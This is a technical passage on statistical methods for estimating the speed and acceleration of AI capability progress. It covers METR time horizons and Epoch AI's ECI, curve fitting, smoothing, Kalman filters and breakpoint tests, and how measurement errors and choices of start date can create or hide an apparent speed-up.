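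Shared errors do less harm when they affect the whole series equally. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the time horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every time horizon is 2.3 times too long, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing slope. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

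The more serious errors affect only part of the series. An old model's time horizon depends mostly on tasks that take minutes, and a new model's on tasks that take hours. If the recorded times for METR's longest tasks are too long, the new models' horizons rise while the old ones' stay the same, and a straight trend bends upwards. ErnestScribbler points out that more skilled people may have worked on the harder tasks, though this could not be tested with the available data. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the measured growth would be too slow.

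### When old scores change

A model's score can change years after its release. In the ECI, a new result for one model can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the scores of every model tested on it. Time horizons change when METR changes its tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) replaced the original set of tasks with a larger one and recalculated the old scores. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

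These revisions changed both the overall trend and the gaps between models. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, so the measured speed rose by 22%. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks but only 1.5 times on the new ones. Combining the old value for GPT-5 with the new one for Opus 4.5 would give a ratio of 2.3, larger than on either set of tasks.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. The new doubling time is within the confidence interval of the old one, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two sets overlap substantially, so we would expect their estimates to be closer together than the interval suggests.

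### The ceiling of METR's tasks

To estimate a time horizon well, METR needs both tasks the model usually passes and tasks it usually fails. The tasks in version 1.1 take a human from about a second to about 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it.

When a model approaches this ceiling, the data no longer limit how high its time horizon might be. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate from about 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

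How an analyst treats such a value affects whether the series appears to accelerate. If the true time horizon is 40 hours and the analyst enters it as 16, the end of the series flattens and any acceleration may disappear. Extending the fitted curve beyond the longest tasks can instead overestimate the horizon, because inflated human times and an overly shallow curve both push the estimate up. It is better to enter the value as "16 hours or more" and use a method that can handle a lower limit.

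Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Also, few skilled programmers can take a month off work to do one.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a newer set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the time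 horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The drop in doubling time from about four months to 3.6, or about 10%, can't be read as acceleration without checking the older models on the same tasks. Switching to the 1.1 tasks had reduced the doubling time by 18% with no change in the AI models. The longer tasks may also have less reliable human times, since METR's expert guesses have larger errors than its timings.

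The ECI and the original time horizon rely heavily on work that a computer can check, which is also the easiest work to train models on. Like Anthropic's index, they may therefore overstate the speed of progress in general, and a higher ceiling wouldn't fix this. Models did poorly on some of the newer tasks that are harder to check. When METR asked models to design evaluations for its own researchers, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

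In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares benchmark forecasts with records of AI use inside companies. After his adjustments, he finds that models complete real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI at an 80% success rate. Time horizons predicted from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long. A constant gap would not affect the speed in doublings per year, but Naam argues that the gap is widening. His comparison has its own selection problem, because researchers may give harder tasks to better models, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved.

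## Estimating speed and acceleration from a smooth curve

The simplest curve whose speed changes is a quadratic, *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*², where *y* is a capability score and *t* is time in years. Its speed is *b* + 2*ct*, and its acceleration is 2*c* at every date. An analyst fits the curve by least squares, choosing the *a*, *b* and *c* that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the scores.

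How much we can trust the fitted values depends on the number of models, the time they cover and the size of the errors. Suppose *n* models come out at even intervals of *d* years, and their scores scatter around the true trend with independent errors of standard deviation σ. Then the variances, which are the squares of the standard errors, are:

Var(slope of a straight-line fit) = 12σ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)*d*²)

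Var(*c*) = 180σ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)(*n*² − 4)*d*⁴)

The variance of the speed estimate is proportional to 1/*d*², and that of the acceleration estimate to 1/*d*⁴, so spreading the same number of models over twice the time halves the standard error of the speed but quarters that of the acceleration.

For the ECI, a σ of 1.5 points is realistic. The 90% intervals that Epoch AI publishes for recent frontier records imply standard errors of roughly 1 to 2 points. With σ = 1.5, the formulas give:

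| Models | Time from first to last | Standard error of speed (points a year) | Standard error of acceleration (points a year per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 year | 1.6 | 11 |
| 15 | 2 years | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 3.5 years | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose the true speed rises from 14 to 19 points/year over one year, an acceleration of 5 points/year². That would be a big change, but with eight models from that year, the 95% confidence interval for the acceleration would be about 44 points/year² wide, so an analyst could not tell whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. The same eight models would be enough to estimate the average speed to within about 3 points/year.

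This is because a curve bends little in one year. With an acceleration of 5, the middle of a one-year curve lies only 0.6 points below a straight line between its ends, which is less than half the typical error of a single score. Over 3.5 years, the gap is 7.7 points. Testing fifteen models instead of eight in the same year would only reduce the standard error of the acceleration from 11 to 9, while spreading the fifteen over two years would reduce it to 2.3.

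Analysts know the average speed of AI progress fairly well. Ho and colleagues estimated the speed of the frontier at 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16).

### The speed at the latest date

People usually want to know how fast capability is growing now, which is harder to estimate than the average speed. In a quadratic fit, the estimated speed is most certain in the middle of the period and least certain at the ends, where any error in *c* has the most effect. With eight models over one year, the standard error of the speed is 5.9 points a year at the end of the period and 1.6 in the middle. With 24 models over 3.5 years, the standard error is 1.1 at the end and 0.3 in the middle.

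A straight line can therefore give a better estimate of the current speed than a quadratic, even when the true trend is curved. If acceleration is 5, the slope of a line through the past year estimates the speed six months ago, which is 2.5 points a year below the current speed. Combined with a standard error of 1.6, that bias gives a typical error of about 3, half that of the quadratic. Over 3.5 years the quadratic is much more accurate, because the line's slope would be almost 9 points a year too low.

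Anyone who sets a baseline for a safety threshold has to make the same choice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes fitting a line to each company's ECI scores and comparing later progress with it. It notes that a longer period makes the trend more precise, but that the choice of period changes the result if progress has already accelerated. Epoch AI estimates progress at 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, so a rule that triggers when the rate of progress doubles would trigger at 16 points a year with the first baseline and 30 with the second.

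### One quadratic through the ECI records

We can try this on real data using the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's table of ECI records. The simplest calculation is to pick a few records and divide each gain by the time it took, without fitting a curve.

| From | To | Gain (points) | Years | Average speed (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (130.0) | 3.8 | 1.27 | 3.0 |
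| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 20.0 | 1.13 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 11.7 | 0.71 | 16.5 |

The speed of progress rose a great deal between the first and second periods and then stayed about the same. The standard error of the last speed estimate is about 2.5 points a year, so the small drop at the end is not evidence of a slowdown.

A quadratic fitted to all 18 frontier records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, instead gives an acceleration of 5.0 points a year per year, with a standard error of about 1.4 by the usual formula. This is weaker evidence than the standard error suggests, because the curve overstates the recent speed. It puts the speed in June 2026 at 21 points a year, but the frontier rose by only 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. A quadratic has one acceleration for the whole period, so it spreads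 the 2024 change in speed over three years and shows the speed still rising at the end.

A straight line through the 13 records from September 2024 onwards rises by 14.2 points a year, close to the 14 points a year of linear progress that Epoch AI describes for this period. A quadratic through the same records has an acceleration of 2.6 with a standard error of 2.5, which is compatible with no acceleration but also with an acceleration of 5 or more. The lack of a visible speed-up since late 2024 is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

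Average speeds also depend on which models mark the boundaries. If we start the middle period at OpenAI's o1 (December 2024, 142.7 points) instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, progress up to GPT-5 was only 11.5 points a year, so the 16.5 points a year that followed looks like a speed-up. This is because starting at o1 leaves the jump to reasoning models out of the middle period. Neither choice is wrong, but an analyst who picks the boundaries after looking at the chart can get either answer.

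The series also has few data points early on. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. This leaves GPT-4 alone at one end of the curve, where it strongly affects how much the curve bends. Its score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and lowering the score by that much would reduce the fitted acceleration from 5.0 to 3.9. The variance formulas assume even spacing, so they don't reflect how much the estimate can depend on one old model.

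A sudden jump can also look like acceleration. Suppose capability rises at a constant speed, except that one release adds 3 points that every later model keeps. Over a two-year period, a quadratic can show a false acceleration of up to about 4 points a year per year if the jump comes late, or a false slowdown if it comes early. thezvi makes a related point about Anthropic. Its public models alone could be read as showing one step up, at Claude Mythos, with no other change of speed, but he thinks its unreleased models rule this out. METR's finding of a speed-up since October 2025, which The Indian Express also reports, concerns Anthropic's models and Anthropic's own index, so it doesn't conflict with a steady public frontier.

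### The choice of curve can decide the answer

The choice of formula limits which accelerations an analyst can find. When Epoch AI compared eight types of curve, it required *c* to be zero or more in the quadratic. That was reasonable for finding which curve predicts best, but such a fit can never show a slowdown. If the true acceleration is zero, about half of all fits will give zero and the rest will give a positive value. With a standard error of 2.5, the average result would be a false acceleration of 1.0. An analyst who wants to estimate acceleration should let *c* be negative.

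An S-shaped curve speeds up until its midpoint and slows down afterwards, so any fit includes a date when the slowdown starts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted one to METR's time horizons and put the midpoint in the past, which means acceleration, measured in minutes, had already turned negative. It also built a model with separate parts for basic ability and reasoning, and found that an S-shaped version matched the existing data far better than an exponential one. That model predicts a plateau in the near future unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning occurs.

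METR's time horizons have kept rising since that paper appeared in February 2026, so its forecast looks too pessimistic. Its comparison of curves was also weak at the time, because it measured how closely each curve matched the few models it was fitted to, and a more flexible curve can match those closely without predicting anything. The paper is still right that the same points can lie close to both an exponential and an S-curve, whose accelerations have opposite signs at the latest date.

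### Letting the acceleration vary

Several standard methods don't require a single formula for the whole series. They all assume that speed changes gradually, and each has a setting that controls how gradually.

**Local quadratic regression** fits a separate quadratic around each date, using the release dates, the scores and a window width. To estimate acceleration in January 2025, for example, the analyst gives the most weight to models released close to that date, ignores models outside the window, and fits a quadratic to the weighted scores. The quadratic's slope at that date is the estimated speed, and twice the coefficient of its squared term (2*c*) is the estimated acceleration. Repeating the fit at successive dates produces curves of speed and acceleration over time. LOESS is a common version of this method, and the Savitzky–Golay filter is a similar method for evenly spaced data.

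The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the width of the window. Suppose the true speed jumps from 8 to 15 points a year on one day and is otherwise constant. A local quadratic with equal weights, centred on that day, gives an acceleration of about 13 with a one-year window, 6.6 with a two-year window and 3.3 with a four-year window. The real trend accelerates only at the instant of the jump, but the fit spreads the change of 7 points a year over the whole window. The one-year window spreads it least, but with eight models its standard error is 11, so the estimate would be hard to distinguish from noise. The two-year estimate has a standard error of 2.3 and would be clearly detectable, though anyone who took it literally would think that progress had sped up gradually over many months.

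At the latest date, the window can include only past models, so the fitted acceleration describes roughly the middle of the window. With a two-year window, an estimate of current acceleration is closer to the acceleration a year ago.

**Gaussian processes** replace the window with probabilities for whole curves. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves in which the heights at any set of dates jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The analyst supplies the scores, their errors and a covariance function, which says how similar the curve should be at two dates. A common choice for the covariance between dates *t* and *t*′ is:

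*k*(*t*, *t*′) = *s*² exp(−(*t* − *t*′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here *s* is the typical distance between the curve and an average trend, often a straight line, and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the time over which the curve can change direction. The calculation starts with all the curves these assumptions allow and gives more probability to those that pass near the scores. It produces an average curve with a range of uncertainty at every date.

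A derivative is a limit of differences between heights, and differences between jointly normal quantities are also normal. Speed and acceleration therefore have normal distributions. The analyst can get their averages and standard errors by differentiating *k*, without measuring slopes on a noisy chart.

The length scale ℓ now sets the amount of smoothing. Before any data arrive, the standard deviation of the acceleration is √3 · *s*/ℓ². If *s* is 3 points, that is about 1.3 points a year per year for a length scale of two years, 5 for one year and 21 for six months. An analyst who picks two years has therefore almost ruled out an acceleration of 5 in advance. The analyst could choose the ℓ that makes the observed scores most probable, but 20 scores often fit a wide range of values about equally well, so a careful analysis averages over that range. Near the end of the series, where data are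 scarce, the estimate also moves back towards the assumed average trend, which pulls the acceleration towards zero if that trend is a straight line.

**Local linear trend models** process AI models one at a time, updating their estimates of two hidden quantities, the current level of capability and its speed. They assume that between releases the level grows at the current speed, and that both quantities may also drift by a small random amount. When a new score arrives, a procedure called the Kalman filter compares it with the prediction and corrects both estimates.

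Suppose the estimated level is 150 and the speed is 15 points a year. Two months later the predicted score is 152.5, but a new model scores 155.5. Some of the 3-point gap is probably error in the score, and some is real. If the filter adds half of the gap to the level, and adds half a point a year to the speed for each point of the gap, the new level is 154 and the new speed is 16.5. The filter calculates these proportions from the size of the errors, so a precise score changes the estimates much more than a very noisy one. The differences between successive speeds are the estimates of acceleration.

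The assumed size of the random drift in speed determines how smooth the estimated trend is. With no drift, the speed is constant and the trend is a straight line, while with a lot of drift, the estimated speed jumps after every release. In short series, the best-fitting drift is often exactly zero even when the true speed varies, in which case the method shows a perfectly steady trend. The basic version always forecasts that the current speed will continue, so an analyst who thinks acceleration persists has to add it as a third hidden quantity.

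A second calculation runs backwards through the data and uses later models to improve the estimates for earlier dates. The latest speed estimate has no later models to draw on, so it can change considerably after two or three more releases. A claim that progress sped up last month is therefore the least reliable claim these methods can produce.

### When neighbouring errors are alike

All the standard errors so far assume that the errors in different models' scores are independent. But models released close together share most of their tests, so they also share many of their errors. A run of scores that are too low followed by a run that are too high can look just like a bend in the trend.

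If the errors of neighbouring models in the series of 24 over 3.5 years have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step along the series, the standard error of the speed rises from 0.29 to 0.46 points a year, and that of the acceleration from 0.62 to 0.92. Both intervals become about one and a half times as wide.

The 18 ECI records tend to fall on the same side of the fitted quadratic as their neighbours. GPT-4 lies above the curve, the next four records lie below it, the next six above, and five of the last seven below. If the errors were independent, the records would usually switch sides more often. The correlation between neighbouring records' distances from the curve is about 0.4, which would raise the standard error of the acceleration from 1.4 to roughly 2. The misses may come from shared errors in the tests or from using the wrong curve, and we can't tell which from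 a chart, but in either case the original standard error was too small.

An analyst can account for correlated errors by including the correlation in the fit, or by using a block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive models instead of single models. Both methods need an estimate of how long errors stay correlated. With 20 models, there may be only three or four separate runs from which to estimate this, so it is sensible to report the interval under several assumed correlations.

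### Looking for a third derivative

The rate of change of acceleration is even harder to measure than acceleration itself. In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) hypothesizes that AI progress is accelerating and that the acceleration is increasing. Orban calls this positive third derivative of capability a jolt. To detect it, the proposed method smooths a benchmark series with a Savitzky–Golay filter or LOESS, fits a flexible curve, calculates the first three derivatives and tests whether the third stays above zero for a sustained period.

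Orban tested a detector on artificial series, where the right answer is known. The detector combined several signs of a jolt, including how long the pattern lasted.

| Noise in the simulated data | Real jolts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

These results are good, but Orban did not run the detector on real scores, so they provide little evidence about AI. The paper defers conclusions about AI until suitable data are available. False alarms would also make up a larger share of detections if jolts are rare. If one series in ten contained a jolt, only about 39% of the detections at the high noise level would be real.

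The definition also fails to separate a jolt from steady exponential growth, although Orban presents jolts as something beyond it. An ordinary exponential, such as *e*ᵏᵗ with *k* above zero, has a positive third derivative, *k*³*e*ᵏᵗ, so it meets the definition. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative is not enough to make doubling times shrink. It doesn't even guarantee that progress is speeding up. On an S-curve, the third derivative is positive again above about 79% of the maximum, where the gains are getting smaller but the slowdown is easing. Orban would avoid this by using only data from before a benchmark nears its ceiling. Taking logarithms first would solve the problem with the exponential, because its third derivative would then be zero.

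Then there is the size of the errors. The formula for the next coefficient, that of *t*³, is:

Var = 2800σ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)(*n*² − 4)(*n*² − 9)*d*⁶)

The third derivative is six times this coefficient. With σ = 1.5 points, its standard error is about 127 points per year cubed for eight models over one year, and 2.0 for 24 models over 3.5 years. A third derivative of 2 would be large, raising the acceleration by 7 points per year squared over those 3.5 years. Yet a quadratic could fit the resulting curve to within half a point everywhere, which is less than the typical error in an individual score.

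Orban asks for benchmarks with at least five years of data. Few benchmarks stay useful that long, so a real series would probably have to join several together, and an error at a join can produce a false bend in the curve. Real models also come out at uneven intervals, and successive models tend to have similar errors. Ho and colleagues simulated some of these difficulties, with models taking a changing set of imperfect benchmarks, and looked for a doubling of the slope, which is a much simpler change than a jolt. Their method falsely detected acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

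## Finding a change of pace with breakpoints

A smooth curve spreads a change of speed over months or years. A piecewise linear model assumes instead that the trend runs straight until a single date, the breakpoint, and then runs straight again at another speed:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *δ* · max(0, *t* − *τ*)

Here *τ* is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before *τ*, so the speed is *b*. It then grows by *δ* a year, so the speed becomes *b* + *δ* and the slope ratio is (*b* + *δ*)/*b*. The two lines meet at *τ*, so the modeled trend can change slope there but cannot jump.

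If we fix *τ*, ordinary least squares gives *a*, *b* and *δ*. To find *τ*, we fit the other three parameters at many candidate dates and keep the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. Suppose an index stands at 0, 8, 16, 24, 39, 54 and 69 in years 0 to 6.

| Breakpoint tried | Speed before | Speed after | Sum of squared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 11.5 | 91 |
| Year 2 | 6.5 | 13.5 | 21 |
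| Year 3 | 8 | 15 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 9.5 | 16.5 | 21 |

The search picks a breakpoint at year 3, but breakpoints at years 2 and 4 also fit far better than a straight line. With noisy scores, any of the three could come out best. The evidence that a trend bent is usually stronger than the evidence for any particular date.

### Epoch AI's breakpoint in April 2024

Epoch AI ran this search on the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 frontier records and tried 5,000 dates as the breakpoint, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period.

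| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Speed after (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap that drew models at random from the data, found the new frontier and repeated the whole search.

The speed before the break is estimated from only six of the 17 records, those that came out before April 2024. Four of the six appeared within about three months, from Gopher in December 2021 (104.0 points) to GPT-3.5 in March 2022 (118.6). GPT-4 then added 7 points in a year, and Claude 3 Opus added less than one point the year after. The line at 8 points a year averages a burst and a near standstill, so it describes neither period well. The burst may not be real, since the 90% interval for Gopher's score runs from 82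 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution with any ECI value from before 2023, though it also says that leaving those models out doesn't change its conclusions substantially.

Ho and colleagues found almost the same break, also in April 2024, on the scale from which the ECI developed. The rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or from about 8 to about 16 ECI points. This agreement confirms the calculation more than it confirms the speed-up, because both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results.

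METR's time horizon is a more independent measure. Epoch AI found that its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which is a smaller speed-up than the ECI's and later than the 90% interval for the ECI's breakpoint. Epoch AI used METR's original tasks. The revised tasks make the trend steeper and would probably give a larger speed-up.

### Testing a date that the data chose

An analyst who knows the date of a possible break in advance can check it with a Chow test. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) explains that this test compares the fit with and without the break and takes its critical value from the standard F distribution. If we treat 8 April 2024 as such a date, the change of slope in Epoch AI's data is about 3.2 times its standard error, above the 2.1 that a 5% test on 17 records requires. A steady trend would produce a ratio this large less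 than 1% of the time.

But the search chose that date because it makes the change of slope look large. In effect, it ran thousands of overlapping tests and reported the one with the largest statistic. The usual theory fails for another reason, which *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) describes for a change in average level. If the true change is zero, the breakpoint's date has no effect on the model, so there is no true date to estimate. The largest test statistic then doesn't follow the standard distribution, however much data there is.

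A supremum test compares the largest statistic across candidate break dates with the largest that would arise under a steady trend. It normally excludes dates near either end, where a line is fitted to only a few models and one odd score can produce a bend. In simulations by Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, false detections clustered at the ends, and requiring a minimum number of points on each side lowered the required threshold.

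The Davies test, named after the statistician Robert Davies, gives an upper limit on the false alarm rate without simulation. If *M* is the largest value of the change of slope divided by its standard error, ignoring its sign, then for a steady trend:

probability of *M* or more ≤ P(|*Z*| > *M*) + (*L*/π) · exp(−*M*²/2)

*Z* is a standard normal variable, so the first term is the ordinary *p*-value. The second term accounts for searching over possible breakpoint dates. *L* measures how much the test statistic can vary as the date changes, and it is about 3.8 if models are released at even intervals and the search covers the middle 80% of the period. With the usual threshold of 1.96, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is then 23% instead of 5%. Raising the threshold to about 2.6 lowers the bound to 5%. These figures apply to a two-sided test for one change of slope without a jump, with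 independent normal errors of known variance.

With only 17 records and an error size estimated from the same data, the threshold is about 3.1. Epoch AI's value of 3.2 barely exceeds it, and the probability of such a result under a steady trend rises from under 1% to between 4% and 5%.

Correlated errors raise the threshold further. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz suggest multiplying it by the square root of (1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between neighbouring errors. That correlation is about 0.2 in Epoch AI's fit, which would raise the threshold to about 3.8, and the break would no longer exceed it. The rule is only approximate here, because it comes from tests for a change in average level in longer series. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) shows the same effect in climate data. In a single test for curvature, with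 no search for a date, correlated errors alone raised the 5% critical value from 1.96 to between 2.5 and 2.6.

Simulation can account for all these complications together. The analyst fits a straight line and generates thousands of artificial series around it, with the same release dates, error sizes and correlations as the real data. The analyst then runs the full search on each series, records its largest statistic, and uses the 95th percentile of these values as the threshold. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends a bootstrap version of this method even where published critical values exist. For a frontier series, the simulation should generate all the models and then select the records, because selecting records also affects the errors.

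Epoch AI judged the breakpoint by AIC and BIC instead of a significance test. Both fall with a closer fit and rise with extra parameters, so lower is better. Adding the breakpoint reduced the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. When Epoch AI resampled the frontier records, the broken line had the lower AIC 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80% of the time. But both criteria treat the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter. Under the Davies approach with independent errors, a broken line could have the lower BIC in up to about 18% of steady series like this one, and the lower AIC in up to about 35%. These figures include slowdowns as well as speed-ups.

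The evidence for a change of pace in this series is therefore moderate, and weaker than an ordinary significance test suggests. The estimated size of the change may also be too large, because analysts usually report a change only if they detect it, and they are more likely to detect it when errors exaggerate it. In Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's simulations of changes in average level, the estimates were 62% too large on average when the test had about a 50% chance of detecting the change, but only 6% to 7% too large when it had more than a 97% chance.

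### Jumps and gradual changes that look like breaks

The trend might also have jumped. A more flexible model adds a step:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *γ* · *J*(*t*) + *δ* · max(0, *t* − *τ*)

*J*(*t*) is 0 before the breakpoint and 1 after it, so *γ* is the size of the jump and *δ* is still the change of pace. If *γ* is 6 and *δ* is zero, capability rises 6 points at the breakpoint and then continues at its old pace.

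As with a quadratic, fitting a broken line without a step can make a one-time jump look like a lasting speed-up. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year for four years and also jumps by 6 points at the end of year 3. With closely and evenly spaced models, the best broken line without a step bends at 2.5 years and goes from 10 to 15.3 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.5. Its typical distance from the true trend is only 1 point, so the mistake would be hard to detect in scores with a standard error of 1.5 points. But a year after the data end, the broken line's forecast would be 7.3 points too high.

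If the series continued to year 6 at the same pace, the jump would be in the middle of the data, and a broken line would be as likely to show a slowdown as a speed-up. A speed-up inferred from a recent large release therefore needs to be checked again once several more models are out.

It is hard to tell whether the ECI contains a jump like this. In the data behind the April 2024 break, Epoch AI put the frontier at 132.3 points with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 and at 136.4 sixteen weeks later with OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. Steady progress of 14 points a year would produce about the same gain, so these scores show no sign of a jump. In Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, the previous record was lower, at 130.0 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.6 twelve weeks later. Steady progress would account for only about half of that 6.6-point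 gain, and the rest could be a one-off gain from reasoning or an error in either score. In the same edition, Epoch AI also divides the series by type of model and estimates gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. One of the eight types of curve that Epoch AI compared allows both a jump and a change of slope.

Gradual acceleration can look like a break too. Vera-Valdés proves that, given enough data, a standard break test will find a break in any trend that keeps steepening smoothly, even though nothing changed suddenly on the date it reports. This is because a broken line fits a curve much better than a straight line does. If the trend is quadratic and models are released at even intervals, the best-fitting broken line bends in the middle of the period and removes 94% of the squared error that a straight line leaves. A breakpoint near the middle of a series could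 therefore come from smooth acceleration.

Epoch AI's records run from December 2021 to November 2025, and the break comes only about four months after the midpoint. A speed that rose smoothly from about 5 to about 19 points a year would give almost the same two slopes. However, the speed has been roughly steady at 14 points a year since September 2024, which counts against that explanation because the speed would have kept rising on a quadratic. Still, the break test alone shows only that one constant speed fits badly. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than a model with one breakpoint assumes.

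### A start date as a hidden breakpoint

An analyst can introduce an unstated breakpoint by leaving out old data. METR (2026) gives three doubling times for its time horizon, each from a different start date.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Doublings a year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.8 |
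| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 4.1 |

The last model is the same in every row of a column, but the speed on the revised tasks more than doubles from the first row to the last. A line fitted only to models from 2024 onward can have any slope and start at any height, so fitting one amounts to assuming a break in January 2024 with a possible jump.

Moving the start date by only a few months can greatly change the estimated doubling time. On the revised tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. The time horizon doubled every 151 days if measured from the March version to Opus 4.5, but every 116 days if measured from the November version. The later start gives a shorter doubling time because it leaves out eight months in which the time horizon hardly grew.

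Estimating how much progress sped up in 2024 requires separate slopes for the periods before and after the change, or one broken line. Dividing 197 by 89 does not show that progress became 2.2 times as fast, because the 197-day fit includes models released since 2024. The errors of the three fits are also not independent, since all three use the newest models. In addition, the 197-day trend combines two sets of tasks, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the revised set.

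METR publishes trends from several start dates, so readers can see how much the choice matters. Someone who quotes only the 89-day figure has in effect picked a breakpoint. If they picked it after looking at the chart, an ordinary confidence interval for the slope is too narrow. For the revised tasks, METR gives a 95% interval only for the trend since 2023 (107 to 161 days).

### The interval for a slope ratio

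The slope ratio inherits the errors of both speeds. Suppose the speed was 8 points a year before a known break, with a standard error of 1, and 15 afterwards, with a standard error of 1.5. The ratio is 1.875. It is easiest to work with its logarithm, whose standard error is roughly the two percentage errors combined:

√((1/8)² + (1.5/15)²) = 0.16

If the errors are independent, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.16 = 0.31 to each side of ln 1.875. Converting back from logarithms gives a range of about 1.4 to 2.6. These data would be good evidence of a speed-up, but we couldn't tell from them whether the speed had doubled. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because a ratio grows quickly when the speed in the denominator is underestimated.

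In a continuous broken line, however, the errors in the two speeds are correlated, because the lines share a point at the break. An error that puts that point too high makes the first line too steep and the second too shallow. The usual formulas, applied to Epoch AI's 17 records, give standard errors very close to those in the example and a correlation of about −0.6 between the two estimated speeds. This negative correlation widens the interval for the ratio to about 1.3 to 2.8. Uncertainty about the date of the break widens it further.

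The ratio's uncertainty often comes mostly from the earlier speed. If that speed's standard error were 3 instead of 1, the logarithmic method would give an interval of 0.9 to 4.0, but the method works poorly when the denominator is so uncertain. Fieller's method, which is more exact, gives 1.0 to 7.1. More data about the new trend would not fix this, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the old one. The same arithmetic applies to METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's models, which is also a ratio of slopes.

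### Detecting a speed-up as it happens

A break is easier to find in the middle of a completed series than while it is happening. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method could detect a break as it happened. In one typical set-up, 600 models appeared over ten years and their capability rose at a constant speed until 2027, when the speed suddenly multiplied. Each model had scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They estimated the models' capabilities from those scores alone, fitted a broken line to the frontier and declared an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold. They varied the size of the speed-up (two-, four- or eightfold), the noise and the share of models that sped up.

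With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Surprisingly, larger speed-ups were barely easier to detect.

The 38% false alarm rate is an average over rates that ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. At a 38% rate, a detection can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, even if the method never misses one. This would raise a 10% probability to no more than 23%. Ho and colleagues, who call the method fairly ad hoc, therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations and combining it with other evidence.

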